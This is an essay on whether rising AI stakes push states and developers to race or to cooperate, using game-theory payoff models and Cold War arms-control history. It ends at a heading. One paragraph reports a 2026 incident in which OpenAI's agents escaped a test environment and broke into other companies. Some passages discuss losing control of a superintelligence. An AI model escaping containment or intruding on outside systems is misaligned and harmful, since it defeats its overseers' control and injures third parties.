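# Whether higher AI stakes intensify races or motivate cooperation between states and developers

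## The two kinds of stakes and how rivals respond to them

In an artificial intelligence (AI) race, states or companies give up some safety to build more capable AI before their rivals do, or to avoid falling behind. Most writing on the subject concerns the United States, China and the frontier developers, which are the few companies that build the most capable AI models of their time. Many officials and executives now believe that AI will decide which countries hold economic and military power. Scholars disagree about how this belief affects rivals' behaviour. It may make them race harder, since none can accept coming second in a decisive technology, but it may also lead them to hold back together, as nuclear-armed states sometimes have, since all of them would suffer if the technology went badly wrong.

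Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the case for racing in 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He draws a comparison with the Gulf War, in which a US-led coalition with technology about 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's destroyed more than 3,000 tanks and lost 31. He argues that a lead of one to three years in the most advanced AI could be just as decisive, and that a few months might be enough if AI systems begin to speed up AI research. Aschenbrenner takes the danger of losing control of such systems seriously, but he thinks a safety treaty is fanciful because a government that recognized the danger would also see the advantage and be too tempted to break the agreement. In his view, safety comes from a lead large enough that the leader can give up some of it to take precautions.

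Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept Aschenbrenner's premise but draw the opposite conclusion. If an AI system could overwhelm a superpower's armed forces, then losing control of it would threaten the state that built it as much as anyone else. Rivals who saw the project coming would have reason to attack its data centres before it was finished. Even if the project succeeded, the few people running it would gain so much power that democracy at home might not survive. The assumptions that make a race look necessary therefore also imply that winning it would be dangerous, so informed states should prefer to hold back if they can trust each other to do the same.

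These arguments are partly about different things. Aschenbrenner's is mostly about what happens to the loser, and Katzke and Futerman's is mostly about what happens to everyone, so the same person can believe both. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the developer Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) both that deciding not to build AI may leave it to authoritarian powers and that building it too fast is reckless.

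### The prize and the shared loss

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all economically and militarily relevant mental work at least as well as people. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses a stricter definition, which requires AI to match the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in virtually every domain, although there is no agreed definition (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, 2026). Either might bring a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defined the phrase in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, meant a lead that allows complete world domination. To meet this demanding standard against a nuclear power, Katzke and Futerman point out, the leader would have to be able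 to prevent retaliation.

High AI stakes can mean a large prize or a large shared loss. The prize is the difference between what the winner and the loser of a race get. It can be enormous even if winning brings nothing new, as long as the loser would be subjugated by the winner. The shared loss is harm to both, such as from losing control of the AI or a nuclear war. A cure for cancer that reached both rivals at once would count towards neither. Roussel and colleagues make nearly the same distinction between the winner's advantage and the harm from uncontrolled superintelligence, which they treat as a public cost because it threatens both the developer and its rival.

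A larger prize can also increase the shared loss, because a state that expects a rival to dominate it may go to war to prevent that.

### Two games and a dilemma

Game theorists have two standard models of such a rivalry. One is the prisoner's dilemma, in which police question two suspects separately and offer each a lighter sentence for informing on the other. Each suspect gets a lighter sentence by informing, whether or not the other stays silent, so both inform and serve longer than if both had stayed silent. In an AI race of this kind, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint to a race. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied this model to American developers: everyone may be safer if all of them slow down, but a company that slows down alone risks losing the race.

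The stag hunt comes from the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters will catch a stag if they all keep their posts, but any one of them can run off after a rabbit and ruin the hunt for the rest. Here nobody gains by deserting companions who stay, since stag is better than rabbit. Each side prefers restraint if the other shows restraint, and racing if the other races. The hunt can still fail because, as the political scientist Robert Jervis pointed out in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), a hunter may suspect the others of misunderstanding the situation or of lacking self-control at the sight of a rabbit, and voicing the suspicion makes desertion more likely. A man who will starve unless he eats today may well go for the rabbit even if he trusts his companions. If, as Aschenbrenner claims, a delay of months could be permanent, every state is in that man's position.

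In a stag hunt, verification, meaning ways for each side to check that the other is keeping an agreement, may be enough to make rivals hold back. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side still has an incentive to race even with proof that the other is holding back. An agreement then also needs penalties, or a long series of dealings in which cheating now means losing cooperation later.

States also face the security dilemma, in which what one state does for its own safety makes its rival less safe. In Jervis's example, Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same ships could seize German colonies and trade, whatever the British intended. When Germany built a powerful fleet of its own, British ministers feared invasion. In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing describes a similar process, arguing that officials who think of AI as a race come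 to see even a rival's precautions as strategic moves, and that mistrust leads to more mistrust.

### What happens when the stakes rise

A simple calculation illustrates the effect of each kind of stakes. Suppose two equal rivals each choose to race or to restrain themselves, and count mutual restraint as zero for both. If only one side races, it wins and gains half the prize, and its rival loses the other half. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, so on average the gain and loss cancel. If one or both race, each side also bears the shared loss, which is the size of the harm multiplied by its probability. The table gives the result for one side.

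| Choices | Prize 4, shared loss 3 | Prize 10, shared loss 3 | Prize 10, shared loss 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| This side races alone | −1 | +2 | −1 |
| Both race | −3 | −3 | −6 |
| This side restrains alone | −5 | −8 | −11 |
| Game | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |

With a prize of 4, a side that expects its rival to show restraint does better by showing restraint too (0 rather than −1), and a side that expects its rival to race does better by racing (−3 rather than −5). If the prize rises to 10, racing is better whatever the rival does, so both sides race and get −3 each, although both would prefer the 0 they would get from mutual restraint. If the shared loss then rises to 6, a side that races alone again does worse than it would under mutual restraint.

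A side gains by racing against a restrained rival when half the prize exceeds the shared loss. Doubling both the prize and the shared loss leaves the game unchanged, so the overall level of stakes doesn't predict whether the sides will race. Returning to the stag hunt doesn't restore the original situation, because restraint now requires much more trust. A side should restrain itself only if the probability that its rival will do the same is at least half the prize divided by the shared loss, which is two thirds in the left-hand column and five sixths in the right-hand one.

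Either a large shared loss or a small prize can thus make AI competition a stag hunt. Katzke and Futerman point to the shared loss. Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, argue that the prize is small because many countries can use the same AI model at once, so one country's gain need not be another's defeat.

However, a warning that an all-out race would be catastrophic does not by itself give anyone a reason to stop. An actor has to think that racing alone would be dangerous or not worth much. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2 and restraint alone 0. When they cut the value of mutual racing to 1 to reflect its dangers, the game remains a prisoner's dilemma. Racing stops being the better reply to a restrained rival only when they also cut the value of racing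 alone to 3, on the grounds that the winner may not achieve dominance, and even then the two choices tie.

Jervis also saw that if a breakdown becomes the worst outcome for both sides, worse even than giving way, the game turns into Chicken, in which two drivers head for each other and the one who swerves loses. If mutual racing in the middle column gave each side −12 instead of −3, a side facing a determined racer would do better to yield, at −8, so each would try to convince the other that it will never yield. Fear of a shared disaster can therefore produce brinkmanship as well as restraint. But if the danger is great enough and every extra racer adds to it, holding back can be best whatever the rival does. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, finds such a progression in a model of two firms. When risk is low, racing is the only outcome;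 at intermediate risk, the firms may either race or go slower; and when risk is high, a slower pace is the only outcome.

*The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* makes an older and broader objection, arguing that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of international conflict. This is a good reason not to treat any payoff table as a measurement, but it weakens the narrower point, that the prize and the shared loss have opposite effects on rivals, less.

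### Why beliefs matter more than facts

Each number in the table represents an actor's expectation, which can't yet be checked because nobody has built a superintelligence. Jervis noted that leaders act on how vulnerable they feel, which may differ from their actual situation. Britain and France faced the same Germany between the world wars, but France felt more threatened and kept the larger army in the years just after the first war.

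In Katzke and Futerman's AI example, the United States is close to superintelligence and puts the chance of losing control of it at 10%. It thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States stops, and it regards Chinese dominance as no better than loss of control. A government concerned only with its own survival will then go ahead, knowing that it is risking everyone's. If the same government puts the chance of a Chinese superintelligence at 5%, it should stop, even though the technology is the same.

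Rivals may also weigh the same danger differently. Suppose one government puts the shared loss at 3 and the other at 6, with the prize at 10 for both. The first is in a prisoner's dilemma and will race whatever the other does. The second would have preferred restraint, but if it understands its rival it will race too, because racing leaves it at −6 and holding back leaves it at −11. One sceptical government can therefore be enough to make both race. Roussel and colleagues stress that states decide based on perceptions, but they leave such differences in belief to future work.

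Some beliefs are also self-fulfilling. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that a state that races may persuade its opponent that racing is necessary, and so create the race it feared. Others overlook an option. Jervis reproduces a 1903 British army memorandum on railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author compared the results if Britain built a line, if Russia built one, and if both did, then recommended building without mentioning the possibility that neither would.

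### A test for events

Beliefs are hard to observe, and public statements are weak evidence of them. As Jervis pointed out, a state that wants cooperation has reason to exaggerate how much a breakdown would hurt it and to play down what it could gain by cheating. A developer seeking investors or favourable laws has its own reasons to misstate its beliefs. To tell whether high stakes caused a particular act of racing or restraint, an analyst therefore has to ask whether the actor believed the stakes were high, and whether it was thinking of the prize or the shared loss. The analyst also has to ask what the actor gave up, whether any restraint depended on what a rival did, and what else could explain its behaviour.

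The second question is whether an actor has shown restraint by giving up speed, money or capability for safety, or has only made statements that required no sacrifice. Roussel and colleagues cite open letters, summits and new government safety institutes as signs that states increasingly fear losing control of AI. They may be right, but a summit declaration doesn't slow anyone down. A developer that postpones training its next model does give something up, because its rivals can use the time to catch up or pull ahead. For racing, the question is whether an actor gave up safety for speed.

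The conditions an actor sets for restraint help distinguish a stag hunt from a prisoner's dilemma. An actor in a stag hunt will restrain itself if it is sure its rival will too, while an actor in a prisoner's dilemma will race even then. Analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai read Anthropic's 2026 proposal for a pause in AI development as conditional, since it would require leading laboratories in several countries to stop together under effective verification. One would expect a player in a stag hunt to make such an offer, but the offer requires little of Anthropic until somebody accepts it.

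Restraint and cooperation often have explanations other than fear of AI. The critic Dave Karpf, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), pointed out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slower pace, and a general slowdown tends to favor the leader. Politicians may restrain AI companies to please worried voters without sharing their fear. In a 2023 poll that Roussel and colleagues cite, 61% of Americans thought AI posed risks to humanity. Trade bargaining is another possible motive. When President Trump allowed the chipmaker Nvidia to sell its H200 processors to China in December 2025, the government was to take a 25% fee on the sales, so the decision is poor evidence of a wish to ease the rivalry. Racing needs the same scrutiny, because a company can rush a model to market for revenue without seeking world domination.

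A developer's restraint after an accident is hard to interpret. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into at least two other companies, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the incident had forced the company to pause training. The pause may have been a response to embarrassment, but an accident may also lead a developer to believe in the shared loss. Restraint that continues after the shock has worn off is better evidence of that belief.

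## What nuclear and biological weapons did to rivalry, 1945 to 1991

The Cold War is the longest record of rivals who believed that a weapon could both decide which of them dominated the world and destroy them all. They raced much more than they showed restraint, and most of the racing came first. The United States had the atomic bomb in 1945 and the Soviet Union in 1949, but they didn't sign a treaty restricting their weapons programmes until 1963 or agree to eliminate any of their missiles until 1987.

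### The failure of international control

In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr warned Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt that an arms race would follow the war, and urged them to open talks with the Soviet Union on controlling atomic energy. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how widely the fear of a shared disaster spread after Hiroshima. Many Americans, including officials, expected atomic bombs to wipe out cities in any future great war, and proposals that would ordinarily have looked naive became government policy.

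The most detailed proposal was the Acheson–Lilienthal report of March 1946, written mainly by a panel of consultants under David Lilienthal, a public power administrator, with J. Robert Oppenheimer as the leading physicist. HistoryCentral's *Baruch Plan For Atomic Controls Announced* quotes the panel's conclusion that there was "no prospect for security" in agreements that relied only on policing by inspectors. Power stations and bombs need the same raw materials, so an inspector would have to guess at the owner's intentions. The panel therefore wanted an international Atomic Development Authority to own every uranium mine and run every dangerous plant. Any government that mined uranium for itself would then be breaking the rules, whatever its reasons. The authority would also spread its plants among several countries so that no state would start far ahead if the arrangement collapsed, which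 would reduce what a state stood to lose by keeping the agreement while its rival cheated.

Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the plan at the United Nations, toughened it by demanding certain punishment for violators, with no Security Council veto. Under the version he presented on 14 June 1946, the Soviet Union would open its uranium resources to a survey at the start, while the United States could go on making bombs. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) notes that the United States would guarantee the elimination of its stockpile only once the authority could ensure that no other state could build a bomb. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union held only two cards, the secrecy of its research and the secrecy of its uranium supply, and that the United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to keep playing.

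Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite order. States would ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and only then discuss how to check compliance. At the time, only the United States had nuclear weapons. On 31 December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan had no chance of being adopted because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

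Each government had asked the other to take the first risk. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have shown American bombers where to find Soviet plants, and reordering the steps would not have solved that problem either. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined and think better policymaking would probably not have prevented it.

It is also doubtful that either government wanted an agreement the other could accept. Stalin had launched a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, and the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* quotes Gromyko's judgment, forty years later, that Stalin would never have given it up. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* recounts one of the few private exchanges on record, in which a Soviet diplomat told an aide to Baruch that Moscow wanted to pursue its own policies without outside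 control. American officials feared the bomb, but few feared a race, because they expected their monopoly to last for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. With US troops going home, American officials also counted on the bomb to hold back the Red Army in Europe. Washington therefore saw the bomb as a large prize, and both governments saw the shared loss as distant. Neither gave anything up, and both bomb programmes continued throughout the talks.

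### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, earlier than most American officials had expected. The United States then had to decide whether to respond by developing a hydrogen bomb, or "super", in which an atomic bomb would ignite a much larger explosion in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Deuterium is cheap and adding more of it makes the explosion larger, so the only practical limit on the weapon's power was what an aircraft or ship could carry.

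The General Advisory Committee, a group of scientists that advised the US Atomic Energy Commission, met on 29 and 30 October 1949 to consider whether to pursue a hydrogen bomb. The committee thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years (General Advisory Committee, 1949). All eight members present opposed an all-out effort, but they disagreed about what to promise. Six, including Oppenheimer and the president of Harvard, James Conant, thought the United States should never build the weapon, whatever the Soviet Union did. They argued that the danger to mankind far outweighed any military advantage, and that if the Soviets used such a bomb, the United States could retaliate with its large stock of atomic bombs. The other two, the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build it. A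 country would have to test a hydrogen bomb to be sure it worked, and Fermi and Rabi thought it highly probable that other countries could detect the test, even without inspectors.

The six saw almost no advantage in having the weapon, which made restraint the better choice against any rival. Fermi and Rabi's proposal was closer to an offer in a stag hunt. However, nobody on the committee proposed leaving the nuclear race. In the same report, the committee urged the commission to study ways of producing more bomb material and to step up work on battlefield atomic weapons.

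Truman rejected both forms of restraint. Senator Brien McMahon and the physicist Edward Teller were pressing for a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb* quotes Truman's complaint about "being blitzed into the thing by the military establishment", though he seems to have had little doubt about the decision. He asked his advisers whether the Soviets could build such a bomb, and when they thought the Soviets eventually could, he decided to go ahead. According to an account in The New York Review of Books, his public statement of 31 January 1950 only told the commission to continue its work, but a secret order in early March called for an all-out effort. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a less powerful design in 1953 and a comparable one in November 1955.

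The physicist Herbert York, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, later concluded in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the committee had been basically right. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet weapon, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness and carried on. Both could be right, in which case the Soviet Union would have raced whatever the United States did, but the United States could have safely waited. Truman never made the offer that Fermi and Rabi had suggested, so nobody found out how Moscow would have replied.

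### The build-up and the missile gap

The United States had about 300 warheads in 1950 and 18,600 in 1960, and its stockpile peaked at 31,255 in 1967. The Soviet Union had about five in 1950 and 1,600 in 1960, then overtook the United States in the late 1970s and kept building. Kristensen and Norris (2013) estimate in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013* that the worldwide stockpile peaked at more than 70,000 warheads in 1986.

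High stakes explain why each side wanted enough weapons to deter the other, but they don't explain these totals, since a few hundred warheads could have destroyed either country's main cities. Norris (2013), in *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*, calls the American numbers arbitrary and partly blames competition among the armed services, which all wanted their own nuclear weapons. In the 1950s an army general told Congress that the army needed 151,000 warheads. The head of the bomber force suggested to President Kennedy that the country needed 10,000 Minuteman missiles. Norris also blames a notion of deterrence so loose that it could justify any purchase, and a belief that technical superiority would bring security, although the Soviet Union eventually matched each American advance.

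Fear of falling behind also drove the race, even when the fear was mistaken. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a warhead to the United States, and weeks later the same type of rocket launched the first artificial satellite, Sputnik. American intelligence later forecast 140 to 200 Soviet ICBMs on launchers by mid-1961. A review in April 1960 found only one operational launch site, according to a declassified history released by the Department of Defense. Kennedy still campaigned for president that year on the claim that the country was losing the missile race. The JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy* recounts that he learned in office that there was no gap and that the United States was, if anything, ahead.

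By September 1961, an official estimate put the Soviet Union's ICBMs at no more than 25, according to the reference article *Missile gap*. Late that year, a satellite provided conclusive proof that Siberia was not full of missiles, as Day's *Of myths and missiles* explains. A later intelligence estimate, published by the State Department, gave 205 to 235 launchers for mid-1964, so the Soviet force reached the size forecast for 1961 about three years late.

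The correction didn't reverse the American build-up. Kennedy had already sped up missile production in the spring of 1961, and the United States later deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. RealClearHistory's *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare* (2021) argues that the episode helped set patterns that lasted beyond the Cold War. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. He now faced a real gap in America's favour, which was one of his reasons for putting shorter-range missiles in Cuba in 1962.

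### From the Cuban crisis to the INF Treaty

An American spy plane photographed the Cuban missile sites on 14 October 1962. Kennedy ordered a naval blockade while his commanders prepared air strikes and an invasion. He put the chance that the standoff would lead to nuclear war at "1 in 3 to even", according to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025). On 27 October American ships dropped small depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. They did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo, which its captain considered firing. The next day Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles. In return, Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey.

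During the Cuban missile crisis, important messages took hours to pass between Washington and Moscow. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teletype link, known as the hotline. It cost almost nothing, and either government could use it without trusting the other, which makes it an obvious precedent for a US–China channel on AI incidents.

In the Partial Test Ban Treaty, signed on 5 August 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain gave up nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. An earlier voluntary moratorium had lasted from 1958 until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, but the treaty held. Other countries could detect tests in the open from far away, whereas telling a small underground test from an earthquake might require a visit to the site, and the two sides could not agree on how many visits to allow. Underground tests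 therefore remained legal, and both superpowers carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. The treaty was a response to fear of nuclear war and also to radioactive fallout from the tests, which had alarmed voters in many countries.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 mainly restrained countries other than the superpowers. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections of their civil nuclear plants. The Los Alamos National Laboratory considers such safeguards part of the Baruch Plan's legacy. States that already had the weapons promised only to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The superpowers cooperated because each feared the spread of nuclear weapons more than it wanted to arm its allies, but they gave up little. The largest American concession was to abandon a plan for a nuclear-armed fleet that West Germany would have helped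 to run.

In May 1972, Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow limiting the superpowers' own missiles and missile defences. One, from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. The other, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, restricted defences against incoming missiles to two sites in each country, later one, with up to 100 interceptors at each. By then both sides had a secure second strike, meaning that enough of their weapons would survive a surprise attack to destroy the attacker. If either country had built a nationwide missile shield, it would have threatened the other's second strike, and the other would have built more missiles to get through. The treaty removed this reason for racing by leaving both populations exposed.

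Satellites made these agreements possible. According to the National Security Archive, American satellites located Soviet launch complexes and supplied data on the number and type of launchers. But photographs of silos couldn't show how many warheads each missile carried, and SALT I let both sides put several on each missile, which they did. The world's stock of warheads kept growing for another 14 years, although a 1972 study published by the US Congress expressed hope that the end of the "deadly, costly competition" might be in sight. In the ABM Treaty, Nixon gave up something he might have lost anyway, because missile defences were expensive and unreliable, and the US Senate had come within one vote of blocking the American system in 1969.

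The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed on 8 December 1987, was the first to eliminate a whole class of nuclear missiles. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, more than two thirds of them Soviet. Inspectors watched the destruction, and each side stationed monitors outside one of the other's missile plants. Even this treaty did not require the two sides to destroy the warheads, and Kristensen and Norris point out that arms control agreements traditionally have not. The treaty followed another scare in November 1983, when some Soviet forces went on alert during a NATO exercise that simulated nuclear war. Reagan later wrote of his surprise at how much the Soviet leaders feared an American attack. Gorbachev also badly needed to cut military spending.

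### The Biological Weapons Convention

In November 1969 Nixon ended the American programme to develop biological weapons and ordered the stocks destroyed, without asking for anything in return. Germs were slow and unpredictable as weapons, and a country with nuclear weapons had little need of them. His advisers also feared that American research would show poorer countries a cheap way to kill on a huge scale. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature on 10 April 1972, banned the development, production and stockpiling of such weapons but provided for no inspections. A state that suspected another of cheating could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

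The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its programme. From about 1973 Biopreparat, ostensibly a civilian maker of vaccines and medicines, ran much of a network in which tens of thousands of people worked to turn anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases into weapons. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after the director of a Biopreparat institute defected to Britain in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the programme's existence in 1992.

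A contagious disease can return to the country that releases it, but this risk of shared harm did not prevent the Soviet violation. The two governments disagreed about how useful biological weapons were. Nixon thought they had almost no value, so he could stop the American programme whatever Moscow did. Soviet planners thought the weapons useful, and some of the scientists involved later said they had believed the Americans were cheating too. Without inspections, neither side could correct such a belief. Vaccine production also gave the Soviet programme a plausible cover.

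### Why some limits held

Jervis argued in 1978 that the security dilemma eases when the weapons of the time favour defence over attack, and when states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. If attack has the advantage, a state that waits may lose everything, so even peaceful states have reason to strike first. If defence has the advantage, a state can protect itself without frightening its neighbours much, and a small lead matters less. When states can tell the two kinds of weapon apart, a peaceful state can show its intentions by what it buys, and it gets a warning when a rival buys offensive weapons.

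Rivalry is most dangerous when attack has the advantage and states cannot tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. It is safest when defence has the advantage and states can tell the weapons apart. If defence has the advantage but the weapons look alike, states still alarm one another, although both sides can usually be secure. If attack has the advantage but the weapons differ, peaceful states can identify each other but must watch closely for an aggressor. Beliefs about whether attack or defence has the advantage also matter. In 1914 Europe's generals thought attack had the advantage and hurried to mobilize, but years of trench warfare proved them wrong.

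Jervis argued that a secure second strike, the assured ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, has the same effect as a strong defence because the attacker cannot gain by going first. This holds even though nothing can reliably stop nuclear missiles, which seems to favour attack. Missiles on submarines were the clearest example, because submarines are hard to find and their missiles were then too inaccurate to destroy the other side's silos. They could punish an attack but could not disarm a rival. A missile that threatened the rival's cities could therefore leave both sides safer than a shield over one's own.

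This fits the timing of SALT I, which came after both countries had put missiles in submarines and hardened silos. It also helps explain which agreements lasted through the Cold War.

| Agreement | What the superpowers gave up | Means of checking | What they kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban, 1963 | Tests in the open | Detection from a distance | Underground tests |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Arming other countries | Inspections of other countries' civil plants | Their own arsenals |
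| SALT I, 1972 | Additional launchers | Satellites | Extra warheads on each missile |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Nationwide missile defence | Satellites | Missiles able to retaliate |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Biological weapons | None | Nuclear weapons, defensive research |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | One class of missile | Satellites and inspectors | Long-range missiles |

A near-disaster preceded the test ban and a lesser scare preceded the INF Treaty, but no comparable shock explains the agreements of 1972. Rough parity mattered for SALT I and the INF Treaty, but the United States was still far ahead when the test ban was signed in 1963. The two most consistent conditions were a way to check compliance and a limit that left each side able to deter the other. The biological convention met the second condition but had no way to check compliance, and it failed. Six agreements are too few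 to separate these causes with confidence, particularly since negotiators tended to choose limits they already knew how to check.

None of the six agreements exposed either superpower to domination by the other. The Baruch Plan, which would have required both to rely on an international authority instead of their own bombs, failed. Cold War arms control thus mostly made deterrence cheaper and less prone to accidents, and it is weak evidence that rivals will forgo a weapon they think decisive.

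Restraint was also slow. Four years after Hiroshima, one plan for restraint had failed and a second country had nuclear weapons. The test ban came after 18 years, the first limits on launchers after 27, and the first elimination of a class of missiles after 42.

### Where the nuclear analogy is weakest

Nuclear deterrence developed after both sides had the weapon. An AI race to reach superintelligence first more closely resembles the years from 1945 to 1949, when one country had a monopoly and the other was hurrying to end it. The United States did not use its monopoly to dominate the Soviet Union, but it had fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 and could not have been sure of winning quickly. Zaidi and Dafoe also point out that the strategic value of nuclear weapons levels off once a country has a secure second strike, whereas AI has no obvious point at which more capability stops being useful. This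 levelling-off made SALT I easier to accept, because neither side had much to gain from additional launchers.

James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, argues that AI would not undo this stalemate. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, he says that a state with AI could escape nuclear retaliation only by disarming its rival in a first strike or by building a near-perfect defence. A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. The rival could counter a defence with decoys, missiles that change course unpredictably, or bombs smuggled into the other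 country before a war began.

Fearon cites North Korea, which has a tiny economy but is fairly safe from invasion because it has nuclear weapons. He argues that if AI leaves nuclear retaliation possible, reaching AGI first brings no sudden military advantage large enough to justify panic. He worries more that AI will help individuals and small groups make weapons of mass destruction, a danger the United States and China could have a common interest in limiting.

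If Fearon is right, the prize is smaller, at least in military terms. But he takes no considered view on AI systems that threaten security as agents in their own right, so his argument doesn't settle the size of the shared loss. Leaders may also disagree with him. Karl Mueller of RAND, in the same collection, stresses that a government may attack a rival's AI project because it believes that a disarming strike will soon be possible, even if it is wrong, and some strategists would use the threat of sabotage as a deterrent. The missile gap shows how long a false belief about a rival's weapons can last, even when the weapons are large enough to photograph.

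Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who study arms control, doubt that governments could verify an AI agreement at all. In their chapter, they place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where civilian and military uses are so alike and so entangled that inspectors would have to see a country's most sensitive secrets. Inspectors at a nuclear power plant learned little about the host's tanks or aircraft, but inspectors of advanced AI might need to see algorithms, training data and plans for their use, which could expose both military weaknesses and commercial secrets. The Baruch Plan faced a similar conflict between reassuring other states and exposing secrets, and the Soviet Union exploited the same overlap between civilian and military work in its biological weapons programme.

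To make military AI easier to recognize, they propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would require, for example, digital watermarks or separate hardware in AI-equipped weapons. Cold War rockets are a precedent. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed ICBMs and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s both had moved the missiles into remote underground silos to protect them and kept the space rockets above ground, which made the two easy to tell apart. This suggests that governments can partly choose whether weapons are distinguishable, and in Jervis's scheme being able to distinguish them eases the dilemma. However, the cartel would regulate how armies use AI and not how capable AI becomes, so it would do little to prevent a loss of control.

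Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who also contributed to the collection, is more hopeful about verification. A computer chip can do only a limited number of calculations a second, and few companies can make the most advanced chips. Inspectors might therefore be able to account for how a country uses most of its computing power and keep the unexplained remainder small. This is the closest equivalent to counting nuclear missile launchers, although Brundage accepts that signs visible from outside would probably not be enough. A finished AI model can also be copied and run on any sufficiently powerful computers, which has no nuclear equivalent.

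The most optimistic reply is that restraint should be easier with AI because the shared danger is greater. The AI Frontiers essay, which restates the Manhattan Trap argument, notes that nuclear weapons need human operators, while a superintelligence would act on its own and could escape the control of the state that built it. A government that cheated on an agreement would therefore endanger itself. The essay concludes that states will accept less reliable checks on each other as a race becomes more dangerous. The earlier payoff model supports this. With a prize of 10, raising the shared loss from 6 to 20 reduces the confidence a side needs in its rival's restraint from five sixths to one quarter.

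An article published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, draws the opposite conclusion from the same danger. It argues that both governments will accept the risk of extinction and race, because the whole world shares that risk but only the winner gains supremacy. This prediction is sound for a government that is certain its rival will race, because its own restraint would not remove the danger. It is much weaker for a government whose rival may hold back, because racing would then create an avoidable danger.

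Both arguments assume that governments recognize the danger. The effects of nuclear weapons were visible from August 1945, but it took the Cuban crisis to produce the first agreements. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that governments may have to decide how to control a new technology before it has done such visible harm. An accident may not prove the danger either, if the state responsible can hide it. Soviet officials concealed the cause of the deaths at Sverdlovsk for more than a decade.

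## The first formal models of AI races, 2013 to 2024

The Cold War offers few examples of rivals racing to build a technology that might destroy them both the first time either used it, so researchers built mathematical models of such a race. They can use these models to find out which assumptions produce a dangerous race and how much each one matters, but not to predict what a government or company will do.

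### Racing to the Precipice

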